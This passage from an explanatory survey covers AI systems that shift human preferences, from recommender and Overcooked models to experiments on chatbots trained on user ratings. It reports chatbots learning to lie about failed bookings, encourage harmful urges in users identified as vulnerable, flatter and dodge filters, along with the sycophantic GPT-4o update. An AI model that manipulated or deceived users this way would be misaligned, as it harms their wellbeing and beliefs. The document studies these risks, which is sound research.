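Carroll and colleagues set their Overcooked example in a kitchen from that study. Players in the example grow to like the job they do, so changing their strategy also changes their reward function.

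The plate lover starts at θ = 0. If the robot carries the onions, each soup is worth 26 to the person, 25 for the score and 1 for the plate. If the robot instead blocks the plates until the person carries the three onions, θ rises with each onion, so the first soup is worth 25 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 26.25 under real-time reward. The second is worth about 27.8, and later ones approach 28. Ten soups are worth about 278 in total, compared with 260 if the robot carries the onions. By the person's original tastes, the ten soups made with blocking are worth only 250, because carrying onions is worth nothing at θ = 0.

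Blocking also takes time. If the robot loses one soup while it waits for the person to give in, fourteen soups with blocking are worth about 390, the same as fifteen without it, so blocking is better only in a longer game.

The calculation assumes that the person gives in. A person who acts strategically could refuse to carry onions for as long as the robot blocks the plates. No soup would then get made, so a robot that expected this would do better to stop blocking them. But by refusing, the person gives up 25 points per soup to protect 1 point of enjoyment, and a robot might doubt that they would keep it up.

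The person also has to refuse before delivering any onions. After one delivery θ is 0.5, so three onions are worth at least 1.5 to them and a plate is worth 0.5. They now prefer delivering onions, which is the job the robot was trying to get them to do. The person prefers onions whenever 3θ is greater than 1 − θ, or when θ is above a quarter.

Nobody has tested these preference dynamics on players, and an observer who saw only the moves could easily miss them. Hong and colleagues also expect that a person who has been blocked for long enough may keep avoiding an ingredient after the blocking stops. This avoidance could come from a new habit, a belief about what the robot will do, or a new taste.

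### Users who click with the future in mind

People can also change their behavior to control what a system learns about them. Suppose clicking video X is worth 5 to a user now, but leads to three more recommendations worth 1 each. Clicking Y is worth 4 now and leads to three recommendations worth 3 each. X gives 5 + 3 = 8 in total and Y gives 4 + 9 = 13, so a user who plans ahead clicks Y.

An AI that assumes the user clicks on whatever they enjoy more will wrongly learn that they enjoy Y more than X. If the user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and compares the totals, they click on Y about 99.3% of the time. The AI would then conclude that Y is worth 5 more than X, when it is worth 1 less.

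The mistake does no harm while the system behaves as the user expects, and here it gets the user better recommendations. It matters when developers use the clicks for something else. If they had to choose one video with nothing to follow it, they would choose Y and the user would lose 1. If they changed the system so that clicks no longer affected recommendations, the user would start clicking on X. A reward learning method that didn't allow for strategic clicking could then infer a change in θ, even though the user's tastes had stayed the same.

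*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models the user and the platform as players in a repeated game. In its worked example, a user avoids a few comedy videos they would enjoy because of what the platform would recommend after they watched them, and both the user and the platform end up better off. In other conditions, strategic clicks mislead the platform, which can hurt users too.

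*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most people will simply pick the option they like best at the time, and that any strategic behaviour will be fairly limited. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues used a music player they had built to test whether people behave strategically. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The songs were chosen at random, so only differences in the instructions could make one group behave differently from another.

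The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. Participants told about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time.

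Some of the participants may just have been following a hint. But people who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure, which is hard to explain unless they were thinking about what they would get later. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving strategically in daily life, such as ignoring content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, or keeping several accounts for different moods. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary users can act strategically when the stakes are small. It doesn't measure how much this distorts the data of a real platform, where people know less about the algorithm and may not be thinking about it.

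Planning ahead may also be too hard for people. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate part decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive part decides how long to stay. The platform's goal is to keep people as long as possible. Suppose tempting videos hold someone for ten minutes on average, while videos they value more hold them for four. Switching to the more valued videos increases viewing time only if the user opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. The user gives up whatever small enjoyment a video would have given with each refusal, and the benefit comes later.

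Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical planning horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they value, while the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective, even though they are the leaders in the game and the algorithm only responds to them. It is harder for a user to stand out when others really do prefer the tempting videos. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show lack of interest, can shorten the critical horizon considerably, because people can then object to an item without giving it up.

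The theorem assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves and that users' interests stay fixed for the whole session. It still suggests a practical step for designers, since adding a "not interested" button is easier than giving users more foresight.

### What counts as a solution?

The standard solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* cites a 1964 theorem that guarantees that one exists in stochastic games with finitely many players, states and actions, if the players discount future rewards. The players may have to randomize, but their strategies need to depend only on the current state. The theorem still applies when payoffs change during play, if θ is part of the state.

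But the theorem requires a reward function for each player, and a person with changing preferences has several. If the person plans for real-time reward, the plate lover in the cooking game will help the robot, because becoming an onion lover raises the total reward. If the person instead judges the future by present tastes, each preference state must be a separate player that controls the person's actions only while that state lasts. The plate-loving player would then try to keep the person from becoming an onion lover. The theorem also covers this version if there are finitely many preference states, but the two versions can have different equilibria.

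It doesn't cover a game in which θ can be any number between 0 and 1. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) cites a counterexample showing that an equilibrium of this simple form may not exist, and gives restrictions on the transition probabilities that guarantee one.

A solution can also be a cycle. *Conversion/Preference Games* (2008) studies games in which players change their minds as they play. In one example, two players move tokens clockwise around a square, and each wants the other's token as far behind as possible. No position satisfies both, so they chase each other forever, and this endless chase is an equilibrium under the paper's definition. A user would be in a similar cycle if they checked videos until the recommendations improved, relaxed, and started checking again after the recommendations got worse.

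Even a stable equilibrium may be bad for the person. In the recommender game, the user gets 2 when both players choose at once, though 4 was possible. If watching the clips for long enough raises their value to the user from 2 to 6, the user will prefer them to cooking videos, which are still worth 5. The recommender also prefers to show clips, so neither would gain by changing, and the user would make the same choice even as the leader. But by the user's original preferences, this outcome is still worth only 2. The equilibrium condition uses only the new preferences to compare the outcome with the user's alternatives, so a developer who checked whether users wanted to change anything would find no sign of a problem.

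Recent work on human–AI teams often describes mutual adaptation as a goal. *Co-Alignment* (2025) contrasts this with RLHF, where only the AI adapts. It proposes a model in which the person and the AI each have their own actions, observations and messages. But the model has only one reward function, so it has no separate record of what the person wanted before the two adapted.

There is little evidence about how such adaptation turns out over time. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that neither the person nor the AI adapts in 23 of them, only the AI adapts in 8, only the person in 12, and both in 7. Almost none of the research measures whether continued adaptation makes the person and the AI better together. According to the review, it could make them worse, because people who keep receiving an AI's advice may lose the distinctive knowledge that made them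 useful partners.

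## Which of these models fits the way AI systems are trained today?

Developers who train an AI on people's reactions are implicitly choosing an objective for a setting where preferences can change. If a click counts as reward when it happens, the user's preferences at that moment determine the score, while a rating given after reading a whole conversation reflects what the person has come to think by the end. Carroll and colleagues used this idea to match common training methods with their objectives. Later work gives some evidence on whether such training rewards AI systems for influencing people in practice.

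### Matching training methods with objectives

| Training method | When people give feedback | Nearest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks or watch time | At each step, while using it | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot trained over whole conversations, with a user rating for each reply | After each reply | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot trained over whole conversations, with one user rating | At the end of the conversation | Final reward |
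| Standard RLHF, counting each token (a word or part of one) as a step | After reading the whole reply | Final reward |
| Standard RLHF, counting each reply as a step | After reading the whole reply | Myopic reward |
| Reward model learned first, then optimized over long conversations | Before the conversations | Initial reward |

Carroll and colleagues present the methods that train over whole conversations as possible set-ups, and don't claim that developers commonly use them.

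Standard RLHF appears twice because the match depends on whether a step is a token or a whole reply. Suppose a rater reads a reply about a medicine. An authoritative opening may make the rater trust everything that follows, and only their opinion at the end affects the reward. If each token is a step, RLHF therefore rewards the AI system for persuading the rater within the reply, but if each reply is a step, RLHF doesn't reward it for making the rater easier to please later. Both descriptions can be true of the same training run because they cover influence over different lengths of time.

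The token version is a somewhat strained fit. It assumes that raters start each reply in the same state of mind, and it treats every shift of opinion while reading as a change in θ. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this. A rater who only comes to trust a wrong answer has acquired a false belief, and their values may not have changed.

Training fits the initial-reward objective when a developer first learns what a user wants and then trains the chatbot in long simulated conversations to provide it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

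### What the match takes for granted

The correspondence holds under three idealizing assumptions:

1. The external state contains enough information to work out the preference state of the person giving feedback.
2. Everyone's preferences change in the same way.
3. The training covers enough preference states and situations for its results to carry over to new users.

Under these assumptions, a developer who tries to learn one fixed reward function actually learns R_θ, where the timing of the feedback determines θ. The developer doesn't have to model θ explicitly, because the system can infer it from the state whenever that helps it earn reward.

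The first assumption is fairly reasonable for a recommender with a long record of someone's clicks. It is much less reasonable for RLHF, where the rater is often an outsider reading a conversation between the AI and somebody else, so nothing in the conversation describes the rater. The system's direct incentive is then to influence raters, and any effect on users depends on whether the same tactics work on users.

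If the system can't tell preference states apart, it learns a mixture of their reward functions. Suppose 60% of ratings come from people who feel as natural Bob does and 40% from people who feel as influenced Bob does, and the data doesn't show which is which. A system that fits the average gives conspiracy content a reward of 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and inaction 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. It therefore shows everyone conspiracy content, although most of the ratings came from people who hate it.

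Carroll and colleagues say such a mixture is best thought of as a privileged reward that may not belong to any reachable preference state. They expect it to create influence incentives too. They think the table's neat matches are probably too favourable to current methods, and say technical precision was not their main aim here. The table is best used to identify whose evaluation counts in a training method, and it can't predict how much influence a particular product will have.

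### How retraining can lengthen the horizon

Retraining also weakens the match with myopic reward, since it can lead a recommender that picks one video at a time to maximize watch time over a whole session. Carroll and colleagues describe the procedure, which some recommender engineers already knew about informally:

1. Train a model to predict the long-term measure, such as the total watch time of a session, for each item the system could show next.
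2. Always show the item with the highest prediction.
3. Record what happens, train the model further on the new data, and return to step 2.

In reinforcement learning terms, the predictions estimate the value of each action if the system then follows its current policy. Picking the action with the highest prediction improves that policy, and retraining estimates the value of actions under the improved one. Repeating these two steps is a standard way to find the policy that is best over the whole session.

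Bob's case shows how this can happen. Suppose a three-step session is scored by total real-time reward, and the first system almost always does nothing but occasionally tries conspiracy content. In its data, showing natural Bob the content at the first step leads to a total of about −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, because the system then goes back to doing nothing, which influenced Bob hates. Doing nothing throughout gives 30. The second system therefore does nothing with natural Bob, but it also learns to keep showing the content to anyone who is already influenced, since that scores better than stopping.

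This changes the next set of predictions. Showing natural Bob the content is now followed by more of it, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. That is more than 30, so the third system converts him. Each version only chose the item with the highest prediction, and nobody programmed any of them to plan a conversion.

The example depends on occasional experiments. A system that always shows the item with the highest prediction collects no data about the alternatives, so its estimates for them may stay wrong forever. Carroll and colleagues rule this out by assuming that predictions are accurate. They add that real platforms often filter or reorder recommendations for variety, and that nobody has studied how much this weakens the effect. Developers can still check how far ahead the outcomes their system predicts extend, because its effective horizon may be as long as the longest of these periods.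 A chatbot trained to predict whether users will return next month is not myopic merely because it writes one reply at a time.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user ratings produces harmful influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, who rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated chatbot.

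Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | What it changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it | Nothing needed to change, because the user already wanted encouragement |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Nothing needed to change, because the user already held the opinion |
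| A booking fails where the user can't see it | Claim that it succeeded, or discourage the user from booking | A belief, if the chatbot lies; otherwise it is unclear |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | Beliefs about the risks, then what the user does |

In the first two settings, positive feedback was easy to get. An ordinary MDP explains the results equally well if its reward is the user's rating and its state includes what the user has said. The developer's mistake is to treat a thumbs-up as a measure of what is good for the user, which is a mistake even if no one's preferences change.

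The user gives a thumbs-up to the lie about the booking because they believe it. They want a ticket throughout, and would presumably withdraw the thumbs-up once they reached the airport.

The smoking example is closest to a DR-MDP, because the chatbot's first message affects how the user rates later ones. A user who tries the harmful activity has a good experience and then tends to give higher ratings. But a fixed reward function could also explain this, if the external state recorded that the user had just enjoyed something. Williams and colleagues programmed the good experience into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. The example therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit such an effect through training, but not that people respond this way.

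#### When only a few users are vulnerable

Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users in which only some were "gameable", meaning they can be influenced by harmful means to give positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

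Average ratings would give little warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve of encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 10% of the time, while all other users do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice gets 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 10% = 88.4% approval. Encouraging only the gameable users raises this to 90%. The developer sees a gain of 1.6 points, which looks like a modest improvement in quality.

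This result is also relevant to the assumption that the state reveals the preference state of the person giving feedback, because the chatbot needed only some clues about how each user would rate it. It usually has fewer clues about paid raters because it can't identify who will judge its reply. It can therefore learn tactics that work on raters in general, but it can't target one rater's weaknesses. Those general tactics may be enough to mislead people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions, an effect that again concerns beliefs.

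#### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The added data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). When only 2% of users were gameable, a chatbot trained without safety data scored about the same as the original on those tests.

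They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to discourage users instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

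That outcome is harder to classify than the lie. Someone who gives up the trip may have learned a relevant fact about the weather, come to exaggerate it, or lost interest in New York. A filter for false statements would catch at most one of these cases.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out hidden reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it doesn't settle the question either.

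The experiments left the effect of a longer horizon largely untested. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but their data don't show it. The experiments also involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the results are much better evidence about what training rewards than about how people change.

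### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, real users received an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

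OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that changes to memory and the use of more recent data had contributed, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings.

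Changing the weights alone can produce such a shift. Suppose a candid reply scores 6 on the other signals and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 7. If user ratings get 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 5.6 to 4.6. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 5.5 to 5, even though users rate both replies the same as before. A fixed-reward account therefore explains the incident as well as a DR-MDP does, and more simply.

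The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. If an update changes what users approve of, their approval becomes even less useful as a check. OpenAI did not report measuring any such change.

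OpenAI explained in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve (quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). This explanation fits myopic reward. A longer horizon might have revealed that users tire of flattery, but it might also have rewarded the model for making them depend on it. OpenAI also wrote that one default personality can't suit all 500 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Pooled ratings from such varied users are likely to produce the kind of mixture that is hard to match to a DR-MDP.

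### Signs of influence in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations and rated each one for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't truly their own, or act against their values.

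The researchers distinguished conversations that could have this effect from those with signs that it had happened:

| Kind of distortion | Signs that it had happened | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% of conversations | The user adopts a conspiracy theory and acts on it |
| Actions | 0.018% | The user sends a message that Claude wrote, then regrets it |
| Value judgements | None detected | – |

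The result for beliefs suggests that some people leave a conversation more convinced of something false, but it doesn't show how often Claude caused this. Many of these users arrived with suspicions, and the study can't show what they would have believed without the chatbot, so it lacks the comparison that an influence incentive requires. Claude most often contributed to the risk by validating what users said, and it rarely invented things outright.

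The regretted messages fit a model with a fixed reward function well. Users complained that the words weren't like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Their values apparently stayed the same, but their actions departed from those values.

Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgements, but this isn't evidence that users' values stayed the same. They could detect such a distortion only if the user recognized it in the same conversation. Someone who came to value different things and was happy about it, like Alice with her fast food, would leave no such sign. Their definition also compares a person's judgements with that person's authentic values, which gives those values a status much like privileged reward. It has no separate category for someone whose authentic values have changed.

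#### Do people reward influence?

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions. This pattern would make training on ratings dangerous, but it could occur without users' preferences changing, because people may already like agreement or want someone else to decide for them.

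In conversations where distortion seemed to have happened, ratings were above average when the user had adopted a false belief, and well below average when there were signs of a distorted action or value judgement, which often included regret. (Signs of distorted value judgements did appear in this sample.) The difference fits the idea behind final reward, that a person who has changed without noticing rates from their new point of view. But in the conversations with above-average ratings, the change was in belief, so an objective based on correct beliefs would reject the user's approval without having to choose between two sets of values.

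These numbers warrant caution. The language model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can decide whether a conversation counts as risky. The sample also comes from users who left feedback, who aren't typical users. The share of risky conversations in it rose during 2025, possibly because Claude had changed, users had begun to confide in it more, or different people were leaving feedback.

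A separate experiment tested whether the reward models used in training favour such replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as a moral judgement made on the user's behalf. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and picked the best using a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. Picking from more replies, which selects more strongly for a high score, did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

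This counts against the simple prediction that any reward model based on human ratings will strongly favour influence. It is less reassuring about the reward model as a safeguard, because the model didn't reliably reject such replies either. Picking the best of 32 replies is also mild optimization, because it only selects from what the chatbot already says. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, each round of training changed what the chatbot was likely to say, and so what users could reward in the next round.
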